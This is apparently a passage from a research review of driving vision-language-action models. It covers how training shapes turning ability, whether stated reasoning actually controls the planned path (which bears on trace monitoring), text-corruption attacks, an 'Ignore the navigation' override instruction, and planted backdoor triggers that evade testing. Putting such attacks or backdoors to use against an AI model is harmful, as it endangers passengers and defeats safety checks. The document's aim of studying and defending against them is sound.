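The model passed 19 percent of AlpaSim turns before the first stage, 51 percent after it and 76 percent after the second. The share also rose on the two benchmarks where the model did not train in closed loop, from 11 to 56 percent on Odyssey and from 3 to 47 percent on HUGSIM.

DAgger accounts for only part of the increase from 19 to 76 percent. The starting model had never learned to turn, and ordinary imitation supplied more than half of the gain on AlpaSim. To measure DAgger's contribution, Gao and colleagues trained the model without the examples from its own driving. This lowered the pass rate by 9 percentage points on AlpaSim, 14 on Odyssey and 15 on HUGSIM, so the examples helped even in simulators where the model had not collected any. Removing the speed rules lowered the overall AlpaSim score but had no clear effect on turns.

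Much of the retrained model's lead on Odyssey comes from reaching junctions that the other models never reach. It passed 47 percent of the 46 turns that all seven models reached and came fifth, although the differences were too small to be conclusive. Its training recordings also overlap with 68 of the 100 Odyssey scenes. Gao and colleagues found no measurable advantage on those scenes, but their test could have detected only a large one.

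### Recovery data

A cheaper approach is to push the car off course on purpose and teach the model how to get back. Developers call the resulting training examples recovery data. Guan and colleagues trace the approach to ChauffeurNet, an earlier driving model whose developers added artificial disturbances to its training examples. The approach seems well suited to turns that fail because of small heading errors.

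Gao and colleagues pushed their retrained model off its line at junctions in AlpaSim training scenes and labelled the path back to it. They then trained the model further, with these examples making up a quarter of each batch. In a test of 27 turns with a deliberate push, it completed 23 without incident, compared with 14 for a control model that trained for the same time without new data.

The improvement did not extend to ordinary driving. Without a deliberate push, the model passed no more turns than the control on AlpaSim or Odyssey, and 17 percentage points fewer on HUGSIM. From the recovery data, the model had learned to find its way back partly by following the route on its navigation input, which was accurate in the training scenes. When the researchers moved the route sideways by 1.75 metres, the model's plan moved by 38 percent of that distance, against 17 percent for the control.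 Odyssey's route often lies metres outside the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the model had driven cleanly before the extra training, it drove 2 cleanly afterwards, and 11 when given an accurate route.

The researchers then made the route unreliable during this training so that the model could not depend on it. This removed the extra reliance on the route and preserved most of the ability to recover from a push (21 of 27 turns). Two versions of this training, each run from three seeds, also produced models that passed 8 and 9 percentage points more Odyssey turns than the models they started from. Gao and colleagues also trained a control for just as long without new data, but for only one of the seeds. Neither version was measurably better than that control on any benchmark, so most of the gain probably came from the additional training time.

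DAgger's examples come from the model's own errors, in proportion to how often it makes them, as the *uTε* bound requires. Recovery data comes from deliberate pushes, which create the errors an engineer expects. A model can learn to correct those without getting better at correcting its own.

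## When the stated reasoning does not control the car

A monitoring program that reads the reasoning trace of a vision-language-action model (VLA) can catch a bad decision only if the car's path depends on the trace. If the model computes the path from other inputs, it can produce a sensible explanation alongside a dangerous manoeuvre.

### Plausible, grounded and causal reasoning

A reasoning trace is plausible if a reader would accept it as a reason for the manoeuvre. It is grounded if the objects, signals and positions it describes match the scene. It is causal if different reasoning would have led to a different path. Researchers usually call this last property faithfulness.

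A reasoning trace can be plausible and accurate about the scene without affecting what the car does. Suppose a model's trace is "slow down for the pedestrian on the crossing", a pedestrian is there, and the car slows down. If the model planned to slow down because the car's recent motion showed that it was already braking, the trace had no effect. If the car later approaches a pedestrian at a steady speed, the model could produce the same trace and fail to slow down.

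Tang, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) surveyed 171 papers in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*. They point out that a planner can drive unsafely because it ignores an accurate reasoning trace or because it relies on a false one. They therefore want testers to check separately whether the reasoning matches the scene, whether the action relies on that reasoning, and whether the car stays safe in closed loop.

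Most tests only compare the text with a reference answer and the path with a recorded drive, and report two scores. Suppose a model gets the text right in 90 of 100 scenes and the path right in 90. If both are wrong in the same ten scenes, they may never contradict each other, but if they are wrong in different scenes, they disagree in 20. Both scores are 90 percent in either case, so they don't show how often the text and path disagree. Tang and colleagues find the same gap across existing benchmarks, because question-answering benchmarks rarely test actions and driving benchmarks rarely examine the reasoning.

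### The decoupling hypothesis

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) proposed that the reasoning in current models is mostly a by-product. Under their Reasoning–Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, a trained model plans mainly from text inputs describing the car's motion and route, and makes little use of the images or its own reasoning.

They tested this by removing one kind of information at a time and retraining. Their dataset, DriveMind, has about 50,000 samples from real drives in nuPlan. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each sample using the true positions of nearby objects and the path the human then drove. The main model was Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows results three seconds ahead, on up to 200 scenes from each of 14 types.

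| What the model received or produced | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, motion, route and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Images, motion and route | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Motion and route only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Images, current motion, route and reasoning, but no past positions | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| Images and reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

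Removing the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the images, barely changed either score, but removing the motion and route data lowered both sharply. Song and colleagues found the same pattern with a second general model, LLaVA-1.6, and with OmniDrive, a driving model whose developers had tried to reduce its dependence on those data.

These results reflect the test as well as the models. If a model without cameras can score 92.5, vision and reasoning can add almost nothing to the score. Over three seconds, with traffic that doesn't react, continuing the car's recent motion is usually good enough. A model might still use its reasoning in situations where continuing that motion would fail.

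Another drawback of retraining is that it compares different models. A model that never learned to reason may have found another way to plan, so its score can't show whether the reasoning model ignores its own text. In a more direct test, Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the reasoning model's trace with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the same model continue from there. Its scores stayed at 92.39 and 92.17. This is better evidence for the hypothesis, although an average score can stay the same while individual paths change.

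The clearest contradictions came from false motion data. In one test, the researchers added a small sideways speed to the car's reported motion and measured how far the end of the planned path moved, relative to the distance expected if the model took the false speed at face value:

relative effect = change in endpoint / (*δ* × speed × time)

Here *δ* is the false sideways speed as a fraction of the car's speed. For a car at 10 metres per second with *δ* = 0.1, the expected change after three seconds is 0.1 × 10 × 3 = 3 metres. The average relative effect at this setting was 2.17, meaning the model's response was on average more than twice as large as expected. GPT-4o, a much larger general model that the researchers had not trained on driving, had a relative effect of 1.35.

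Some response to false motion data is reasonable, since a driver has good reason to trust a speedometer. The result of a second test is harder to excuse. Song and colleagues mirrored the car's past positions, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every output they inspected by hand (they do not report how many), the reasoning still matched the images, for example by arguing for a left turn, while the path followed the false history to the right.

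Song and colleagues also measured the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes at a given layer. In the final layer, 27 percent of the attention during planning went to the motion and route data, 19 percent to the reasoning and under 2 percent to the images. They interpret this as an almost complete disconnect between reasoning and planning, which seems too strong given the 19 percent. Attention is also weak evidence of influence, because a model can attend to text that doesn't change its output.

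Reinforcement learning did not restore the connection between the reasoning and the path in these experiments, and the reasoning model's closed-loop score fell slightly, to 91.74. The training rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and a correct output format, but not agreement between the reasoning and the path. The experiments therefore don't test what happens when developers train for that agreement directly.

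### Consistency training in Alpamayo

NVIDIA trained *Alpamayo-R1* with a reward for consistency between its stated reasoning and its driving. NVIDIA reports that the reinforcement-learning stage improved consistency by 37 percent and the quality of the reasoning, as graded by another model, by 45 percent.

Some of the improvement in consistency could come from clearer wording. The program that checks the trace recognises a fixed list of decisions and awards zero if it can't find one, so a model can earn more reward by stating its decisions in terms the program recognises, without changing its path. Even real agreement between the trace and the path would not show that the trace determined the path.

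Learning from reasoning traces did make the planned paths more accurate. On a set of difficult recorded scenes, the best of six paths from a small version of the model was on average 0.868 metres from the human driver's path, against 0.994 metres for a version trained on paths alone. NVIDIA reports that in 75 difficult AlpaSim scenes, the reasoning model left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters than a model that outputs only paths.

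Song and colleagues found that reasoning made no difference, but their test scenes left little room for improvement, so their finding may not contradict NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's improvement could also occur without the path following the reasoning text. Learning to explain decisions could teach the language model to detect relevant objects. The action expert, which produces the path, uses the language model's internal state for the images as well as for the reasoning text, so the benefit could remain even if the model generated no reasoning text while driving.

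Correct descriptions can also help when someone else supplies them. In *DriveAction*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked twelve general vision-language models to choose driving actions in real scenes. Accuracy fell by 8 percent on average when the researchers withheld the answers to earlier questions about what was visible and what it meant for the driver. This shows that correct information is useful, but not that a driving model uses the reasoning it generates itself.

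It is unclear which Alpamayo versions had the consistency training. NVIDIA's paper presents reinforcement learning as the last training stage of Alpamayo-R1. But two 2026 studies that tested published weights, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues) and *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues), describe Alpamayo-R1 as trained without reinforcement learning and Alpamayo-1.5 as trained with it. The most likely explanation is that NVIDIA released R1 weights from before that stage. If so, neither team tested the model that showed the 37 percent improvement.

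Manalu and colleagues write that R1 and 1.5 differ only in this last stage, but Nguyen and colleagues write that 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. A difference in results between the two versions may therefore not be due to reinforcement learning alone.

### Editing a model's own reasoning

Manalu and colleagues, at KAIST in South Korea, tested four released VLAs: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. Earlier work by Song and colleagues included a test with replaced decisions, which the KAIST researchers overlook when they say that work did not intervene on the reasoning of a fixed model. The KAIST study still goes much further, because it measures how far each path moves and controls for changes in wording.

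The scenes come from two collections of real recordings, 799 from DriveLM and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. For each scene, the model first produces its own reasoning and path. The researchers then edit the reasoning, feed it back and let the model plan again with the same images, motion data and random seed. They use five edits:

- deleting the text
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length
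- replacing the decision with one from another scene
- having a language model rewrite the decision into a different one
- replacing the decision with its opposite, using a fixed template

A path can also move simply because the wording is different. To correct for this, the researchers have a language model paraphrase the original reasoning, measure how far the paraphrase moves the path, and subtract that distance:

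effect of the edit = *D*(edited, own) − *D*(paraphrased, own)

*D* is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths, and "own" is the path the model plans from its unedited reasoning. The calculation does not use the human driver's path, so the result measures how much the plan changes, not whether it gets better or worse.

In one of the study's examples, "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" becomes "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". A paraphrase could be "Move slightly left because a stationary truck is blocking the right side". Suppose a path has only three points. With the rewritten sentence, they lie 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6 metres from their original positions, an average of 0.9 metres. With the paraphrase, the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.45 metres, an average of 0.25 metres. The effect of the edit is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65 metres.

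To judge whether a shift of 0.65 metres is large, Manalu and colleagues compare it with the shift caused by blanking out all the model's cameras. For Alpamayo-1.5, blanking moves the path by 3.28 metres on average, so the edit in the example would have about 20 percent (0.65 / 3.28) of the effect of removing all vision.

The table gives the measured effects on this scale, calculated from the study's average distances.

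| Model and recordings | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

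AutoVLA and ORION react more to missing or meaningless reasoning text than to a change in its meaning. Averaged over both models, deleting the text or replacing it with filler has 15.65 percent of the effect of blanking the cameras, while the three edits that change the stated decision have 3.26 percent. For ORION, rewriting the decision moves the path no further than paraphrasing the text does. AutoVLA behaves much the same on both sets of recordings, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of scenes.

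Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. All three changes to the decision in its reasoning text move its path, by 14 to 19 percent as much as blanking the cameras does, while deleting the text moves the path no more than paraphrasing it does. This matters for safety because the text normally adds little, but a wrong decision in it can still change where the car goes.

Alpamayo-R1 is less consistent. It reacts to rewritten decisions but hardly at all to negated ones or to decisions from other scenes. Manalu and colleagues do not explain this difference.

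### How much the edits can show

Deleting the reasoning or replacing it with filler may give a model input it never received in training. Tang and colleagues warn that an edit is informative only if the model could plausibly receive the edited reasoning, and an empty trace or a row of full stops may not qualify. AutoVLA may have responded strongly to missing text because the input was unfamiliar. Its weak response to changed decisions is more informative, because those edits are ordinary sentences.

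The subtraction can also hide an effect because it compares distances and ignores direction. If a paraphrase moves the path half a metre to the left and a rewritten decision moves it half a metre to the right, the formula gives zero, although the two paths are a metre apart. A result near zero means only that the edit moved the path no further than a paraphrase did, and the model may still have responded to the change in meaning.

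The camera-blanking scale makes most effects look small. Blanking the cameras can disrupt the whole plan, whereas a model that perfectly followed an instruction to nudge right instead of left might move its path by only a metre or so. A text effect 19 percent as large as the blanking effect therefore does not mean that the text accounts for 19 percent of the decision. The scale is also specific to each model, so a model whose path changes drastically when the cameras are blanked will seem less dependent on text.

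### Removing the object from the images

In the other half of the KAIST study, the researchers change the scene and let the model produce new reasoning. If the trace gives a stopped truck as the reason for a manoeuvre, they erase the truck from every camera image. This tests whether the reasoning is grounded in the scene and whether the path changes along with the reasoning.

To choose what to erase, the researchers use a program that extracts the object's name from the trace. A detector then finds the object in the first image that shows it, and a segmentation model outlines it in that image and the ones that follow. The researchers correct the outlines by hand, then fill in the background with ObjectClear, a program that also removes shadows and reflections. Five people rated ObjectClear's results 4.61 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.65 and 3.40 for two alternatives. The researchers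 discarded scenes in which any sign of the object remained, such as the red glow of a deleted car's tail lights.

The researchers produced edited scenes for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. They left out ORION because most DriveLM scenes have no single object that they could remove.

The new reasoning never described the removed object as still present in these scenes. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the reasoning is grounded in the scene, since a model can leave a removed truck out of its reasoning and still get the distance to a pedestrian wrong.

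The planned path did not always match the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original reasoning was to nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck removed, the reasoning changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues checked all the outputs by hand but report only examples of such contradictions, so readers cannot tell how common they are.

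### Left, right and the shape of the road

For the study's most striking result, which required no editing, Manalu and colleagues selected scenes in which a model's reasoning included a move left or right and checked whether its path ended on that side.

| Model and recordings | Scenes where text and endpoint agree | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
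| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

For both Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicts the endpoint no better than chance. The median endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths are one centimetre apart, compared with 7.06 metres for AutoVLA on DriveLM.

But the endpoint is a poor measure of a small manoeuvre. A car that nudges left around a parked truck moves perhaps half a metre and then returns to its lane. At 10 metres per second, it covers 60 metres in six seconds. If the road bends right with a radius of 200 metres, the car ends up about 60² / (2 × 200) = 9 metres to the right of where it started, and the study would count a correct description of the nudge as a contradiction.

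AutoVLA does well by the same measure, even on the same recordings, which suggests that bends aren't the whole explanation. But the two models may be describing different manoeuvres. A gap of seven metres seems to come from turns at junctions, where the endpoint is a good measure, while the study's examples from Alpamayo are mostly nudges. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, so its text and path could agree because both follow that instruction.

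The editing results are another reason for caution. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the endpoint of its planned path 2.09 metres further than a paraphrase did, so the text has some influence on where the path ends. A fairer test would measure each path relative to the centre of the lane, or compare the paths the model plans from "left" and "right" texts in the same scene, since a bend would affect both equally. Until someone runs such a test, 71 out of 155 is weak evidence of how often Alpamayo-1.5 contradicts itself, though the individual examples show that it sometimes does.

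### Agreement without influence

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber (a different group from the developers of LEAD) compared agreement and influence directly in June 2026. They tested ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 in CARLA, on simple roads that each had one important feature, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car or a traffic light. Three language models labelled each trace, and on 200 samples the majority label almost always matched a human's.

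ORION did worst on most measures of text quality. When a pedestrian was in its lane, its text mentioned nonexistent objects in 50 to 72 percent of cases, depending on the distance, compared with 17 to 21 percent for the Alpamayo models. Of 126 ORION traces the researchers inspected, 14 percent contained contradictory statements, while the rate for the Alpamayo models was below 0.2 percent.

Yet ORION's text agreed best with its driving. The instruction in its text to accelerate, slow down or keep its speed was compatible with its actions 74 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the situation. For Alpamayo-1.5, agreement fell to 13 percent at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car in its lane. This is partly because the model brakes early and is soon crawling, while its text still includes an instruction to slow down. The measure counts this as a disagreement, although the car has already slowed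 down.

Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the models' text, as Manalu and colleagues did, but also recorded whether the planned path became longer or shorter. As a check, they used the same procedure to feed each model its own text, and the plans barely changed. The table shows the average change in the distance ORION planned to travel in three seconds on an empty city street.

| Text given to ORION | Change in planned distance |
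|---|---|
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so stop | +0.19 m |
| The traffic light is red, so stop | +0.22 m |
| A trace of its own that had made it brake | −0.43 m |
| The same trace with the words shuffled | −0.42 m |
| The word "depicts" repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |

Instructions to stop made ORION plan to drive further. The trace that had made it brake contained a decision to maintain speed, and it made ORION brake just as much with its words in random order. In closed loop, the text about a pedestrian raised the car's average speed from 6.45 to 8.17 metres per second. ORION's text therefore affects its driving, but not through what the words mean. The high agreement between the text and the planned path must come from both responding separately to the same images.

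Alpamayo-1.5 changed its plan according to the meaning of the text. Text about a stationary car in its lane shortened the distance it planned to travel in two seconds by 0.39 metres, and text about a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 metres. In closed loop, the false report of a stationary car left it 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. Alpamayo-R1 responded in the same directions but less strongly, and text about a stationary car shortened its planned distance by only 0.07 metres.

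The two 2026 studies used different scenes, edits and measures, but both found that the meaning of the stated reasoning affects how Alpamayo-1.5 drives and hardly affects ORION. This difference between the models is therefore more credible than any single percentage. The results also show that agreement scores can rank models in the wrong order if the aim is to find out which model's explanations are true.

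### When following the text is dangerous

An explanation that controls the car can also cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues put a real obstacle in front of Alpamayo-1.5 in the simulator and kept replacing its reasoning with text about a clear road and a decision to accelerate. With its own reasoning, the model always stopped. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four, but it still stopped for a car in its lane every time. The researchers suggest that a large, obvious obstacle can override the text and a less visible one cannot, though four trials per condition are too few to establish how large or obvious the obstacle must be.

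The model's own reasoning traces can also cause it to fail. On an empty suburban road, Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck in all four trials while its traces mentioned speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers replaced the traces with an instruction to accelerate, it completed the route every time.

A model whose driving does not depend on its text would avoid such errors, which is a real advantage given how often ORION's text includes imaginary objects. ORION's plans depend only weakly on what its text means, which protects the car from false sentences about the road, but text that happens to trigger a learned pattern can still change those plans. For example, repeating "depicts" 150 times in each part of its trace shortened its planned distance by 3.7 metres.

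These effects may be smaller in a real car. NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real images, and Nguyen and colleagues expect the models to rely more on text in CARLA because it is unlike their training data. The researchers treat the measured effects as upper limits, but expect their direction to hold. The KAIST study used real images, but it was open-loop, so it can't show whether a changed path would have led to a collision or whether the model would have corrected it a moment later. Neither team edited a model's reasoning while it was driving a car on a real road.

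The results still affect how an engineer could use a reasoning trace as a safety check. In a model like Alpamayo-1.5, a false statement in the trace can lead to a dangerous path, so a monitor would have to compare the trace with the scene before the action expert uses it. The monitor would have to check the path itself in a model like ORION, where even a correct trace gives little information about how the model chose that path.

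## Unusual instructions and planted triggers

Many VLAs also take text as an input, such as a passenger's request or a navigation command. Driving benchmarks normally supply this text in one correct wording. In a car, passengers can phrase the same request in many ways, and speech recognition software may transcribe accented speech incorrectly or split a sentence in the wrong place. A model can therefore pass every standard route without being tested on these variations.

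### Reworded, vague and misspelt instructions

In *ICR-Drive*, Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) tested LMDrive and BEVDriver, two driving models that follow written instructions. They reran the same CARLA routes with the same weather, traffic and random seed, and changed only the instructions. For example, they replaced "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" with "Just up ahead, take a left" (reworded), "Make a turn up ahead" (vague), "turm left at the junciton" (misspelt) or "Ignore the navigation and turn right" (contradictory). The table shows average driving scores.

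| Instructions | LMDrive, short routes | BEVDriver, short routes | LMDrive, full set | BEVDriver, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Reworded | 55.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| Vague | 55.2 | 60.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Misspelt | 56.0 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 42.8 |
| Contradictory | 36.8 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

On the short routes, rewording alone lowered LMDrive's score by 15 points. On the full set, which has longer and more complex routes, LMDrive did better with reworded or misspelt instructions than with the originals. But when GPT-4o, rather than a fixed set of templates, produced the misspelt instructions, LMDrive lost 5 points. Hamid and colleagues suggest that on difficult routes, where the model often fails anyway, a new wording occasionally happens to help. Ordinary variation between CARLA runs could also explain the gains. The losses on the short routes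 are more convincing because every kind of change lowered both models' scores, whether templates or GPT-4o produced it.

Not all of these losses are failures of the model. "Make a turn up ahead" omits the direction, so a careful human driver could also choose the wrong road. A car that obeys a contradictory instruction leaves the scored route, so a 33-point loss shows that the override worked, not that the car drove dangerously.

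A test that counted only violations would have missed the problem. With vague instructions on the short routes, BEVDriver completed 62 percent of the distance instead of 81 percent, but its infraction score improved from 0.87 to 0.97 (1 means no violations), partly because the car drove less.

### Corrupted text in Alpamayo

LMDrive and BEVDriver depend on their instructions to navigate, so some sensitivity to wording is unsurprising. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1, which appears to be the released version of Alpamayo-R1, and Alpamayo 1.5. They kept the images the same but corrupted the text input with typos, odd capitalisation and similar changes that left its meaning recoverable.

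In the open-loop test, the researchers tried up to 100 corrupted versions of the text for each of 195 recorded samples and counted a success if any version worked. By this measure, they changed some part of Alpamayo 1's reasoning in up to 89 percent of samples. That figure describes how often a persistent attacker could succeed, not how often a random error would matter. In the closed-loop test, which is closer to normal use, the model received one randomly corrupted text at each step of 50 AlpaSim clips, with no search for a harmful one.

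A car in closed loop drifts from the recorded human drive even with clean text. To avoid blaming the corruption for this drift, Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtract it at each moment:

excess deviation = *d*(corrupted run, recording) − *d*(clean run, recording)

Here *d* is the distance between the car and the human driver's position at the same time. If the car is 1.1 metres away with corrupted text and 0.4 metres away with clean text, the excess is 0.7 metres. A clip counts as a successful attack if the excess stays above 0.5 metres for at least four consecutive steps. For reasoning, a language model scores how much the meaning of each trace has changed, and the excess is calculated by the same kind of subtraction.

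| Closed-loop result | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Path deviates by more than 0.5 m | 72% | 48% |
| Path deviates by more than 3 m | 32% | 20% |
| Reasoning changes, depending on the aspect scored | 48–62% | 40–44% |

The reasoning rates are less certain than they look in the table, because an appendix to *ReasonBreak* gives 76 to 90 percent for what seems to be the same setting.

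The measure can count a deviation without a crash or even a mistake, because it compares positions at the same moment. A car on exactly the right path at 10 metres per second reaches the 0.5-metre threshold if it is 0.05 seconds late. The 3-metre rates are better evidence of a substantial change, although even a 3-metre deviation could be a harmless delay.

The subtraction also removes less randomness than it seems to. If two runs with clean text can differ by chance, one of them will sometimes be half a metre further from the recording than the other. Scoring pairs of clean runs the same way would show how much of the 72 percent comes from chance.

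Changes in reasoning and changes in path were only weakly correlated. The reasoning often changed while the path stayed much the same, and the path sometimes changed a lot while the reasoning barely changed. This fits the evidence that stated reasoning has limited influence on how the car drives. In open-loop tests of Alpamayo 1, the share of plans with a collision rose from 9.8 to 15.6 percent when corrupted text made the path at least a metre less accurate, but fell slightly when the text changed the reasoning.

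The closed-loop effects on safety were smaller than the headline rates. In clips where the corruption succeeded, Alpamayo 1 had about three or four more collisions than with clean text. Cars that left the road or entered the wrong lane did so 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier on average. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, and corruption sometimes reduced this. Teymoorianfard and colleagues reasonably treat that reduction as a sign of unstable driving, not a benefit. But unstable driving also makes it harder to attribute a few extra collisions to the text.

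A simple filter greatly reduced the success of these attacks in open-loop tests. It converts the text to lower case, removes stray symbols and replaces misspelt words with the closest match from a short list, adding almost no delay. It can't correct an instruction that is spelt correctly but wrong. A developer could protect a standard prompt by fixing it in software, so that it doesn't pass through a speech recogniser. Navigation commands have to vary, which makes them a more realistic source of errors. Corrupting these commands for Alpamayo 1.5 made the path at least a metre less accurate in only 12 percent of open-loop samples, even though the researchers could try many versions.

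Correctly spelt malicious instructions had little effect on either model. This could mean that the models follow legitimate instructions and reject harmful ones, which would be reassuring, or that they ignore most instructions.

### Do driving models follow instructions?

A car that turns left when told to might have turned left anyway. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) tests for this by running each scene twice from the same starting state, with two instructions that are both safe and feasible but incompatible, such as turning left and going straight. A model that always turns left would complete half of these instructions but never both in a pair.

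The benchmark has 64 pairs in CARLA, each in three wordings, and 30 pairs in AlpaSim. Instructions include single manoeuvres, keeping a speed, parking in a named space and visiting two places in order. A program checks whether the car did everything the instruction required. For "Park in space B204", the car must stop inside that space, at a valid angle, for long enough. Drivers with access to the simulator's hidden information completed both halves of every pair, so the tasks are possible.

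The table converts the published CARLA percentages into counts.

| Model | Requests completed (of 384) | Pairs completed (of 192) |
|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 47 | 0 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 31 | 2 |
| SimLingo | 30 | 2 |
| Qwen-Drive | 7 | 0 |
| OneVL | 2 | 0 |
| Impromptu-VLA | 1 | 0 |

Of the 118 completed requests, 110 (93.2 percent) had no successful counterpart. You et al. present this as the main evidence that the models lack reliable control through language. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure mostly reflects how rarely the models completed any request. A driver that succeeded on a random 8 percent of requests would also have no successful counterpart for about 92 percent of its successes.

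LMDrive's results are stronger evidence of a fixed habit. It completed 14 requests in all three wordings, which accounts for 42 of its 47 successes, and never completed the opposite of any of them. Random failure would not produce such a consistent pattern, although one request in a pair can be harder to drive than the other.

An open-loop test on recordings from Waymo, the robotaxi company, does not require the model to carry out the manoeuvre. You et al. took 441 pairs of reference paths. The two paths in each pair called for different instructions and were 3.96 metres apart on average. When four models were given the two instructions, the paths they planned differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres. These models seem to have planned nearly the same drive whatever the instruction was, although a small difference can be enough for some requests.

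Models can sometimes follow either of two opposite instructions. Alpamayo 1.5 passed a slow vehicle when told to pass and stayed behind it when told to follow. In another scene, the model was told "Do not overtake; remain behind the slow truck", but it overtook. Its text also described overtaking, so checking whether the text matched the path would have found nothing wrong.

The strict scoring also counts some partly successful attempts as failures. For example, SimLingo turned left for all three wordings of one request, but two of the runs failed the safety check. Under weaker criteria, SimLingo completed 36 percent of the CARLA pairs and Alpamayo 1.5 completed 31 percent. The true ability to respond to instructions may therefore be well above 1 percent, although a car could meet two loose criteria without changing its behaviour much.

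In the AlpaSim scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions, never left the road and had a driving score of 97.17. It completed 7 of 60 requests and none of the 30 pairs. A benchmark that scored only the driving would rate this model as almost perfect. Ignoring a passenger can be dangerous, for example if the passenger asks the car to stay behind a truck for a reason the model has not detected.

LMDrive avoided danger in five of six additional CARLA scenes where the instruction conflicted with safety or could not be carried out. It gave a complete, correct response in only two, both times by refusing the instruction. None of the six models succeeded in any of their 24 combined attempts at scenes that called for a safe alternative manoeuvre.

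Cars on sale already accept this kind of input. 42how's *LI Auto i8 Launches* describes a VLA from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto that responds to spoken requests such as "drive slower". Li Auto began sending a second version to nearly one million users in September 2026, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026). None of the three studies tested Li Auto's system, so their rates are weak evidence of how it handles a misheard request. The paired test would also work on a closed track if testers could restore the same starting conditions.

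### Triggers that someone planted

The failures described so far are accidental. LMDrive lost its way when an instruction was reworded, and even the attacks in *ReasonBreak* exploit a weakness that arose unintentionally in training. A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a condition that someone has deliberately linked to harmful behaviour by tampering with the model or its training data. The condition could be an object in view, a phrase or a particular driving situation.

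A model with a planted trigger can pass ordinary tests because it behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent. Enough random testing will eventually find a rare accidental trigger, but an attacker who knows the test routes can choose a condition that none of them contains, so repeating those routes won't reveal it. An accidental weakness also often affects a range of related situations, such as many kinds of unfamiliar obstacle, while an attacker can try to make the trigger so narrow that testing similar conditions doesn't set it off.

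A tester who sees a car accelerate after an odd phrase can't tell from the driving alone whether someone planted the response. That requires evidence about where the data and weights came from and who could change them. The right repair also depends on the cause. More varied training examples may fix an accidental failure, but retraining on data that still contains the planted examples may restore the trigger. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey that covers robots as well as cars, that developers often train VLAs on possibly unvetted demonstrations from many sources. They separate such training-time threats from attacks on a finished model's inputs because the two need defences at different stages. A text filter like the one in *ReasonBreak* does not stop a trigger that is an ordinary, correctly spelt word.

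*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) showed that a backdoor can also depend on which part of a model is running. It studied "supernets", which contain a huge number of smaller networks and switch between them as conditions change. A car might use a slower, more accurate network in a storm. The backdoor worked about 99 percent of the time when the targeted network was active and stayed dormant in most of the others. Finding it required checking 66 of the smaller networks on average, and up to 250 in the hardest cases, so detection took roughly 66 times as much computing on average as checking a single network.

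Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* goes much further than these experiments. It describes hackers taking control of a robotaxi and holding its passengers hostage, and calls the extra checking infeasible. Oygenblik and colleagues tested image classifiers, including one for traffic signs, not a driving car. The page also compares detection to finding one straw among 10 quintillion, but if 66 random checks are enough on average, about one network in 66 must reveal the backdoor. A carmaker could probably run that many checks before a major release. It would be harder to develop a method that recognises the backdoor when the right network is tested.

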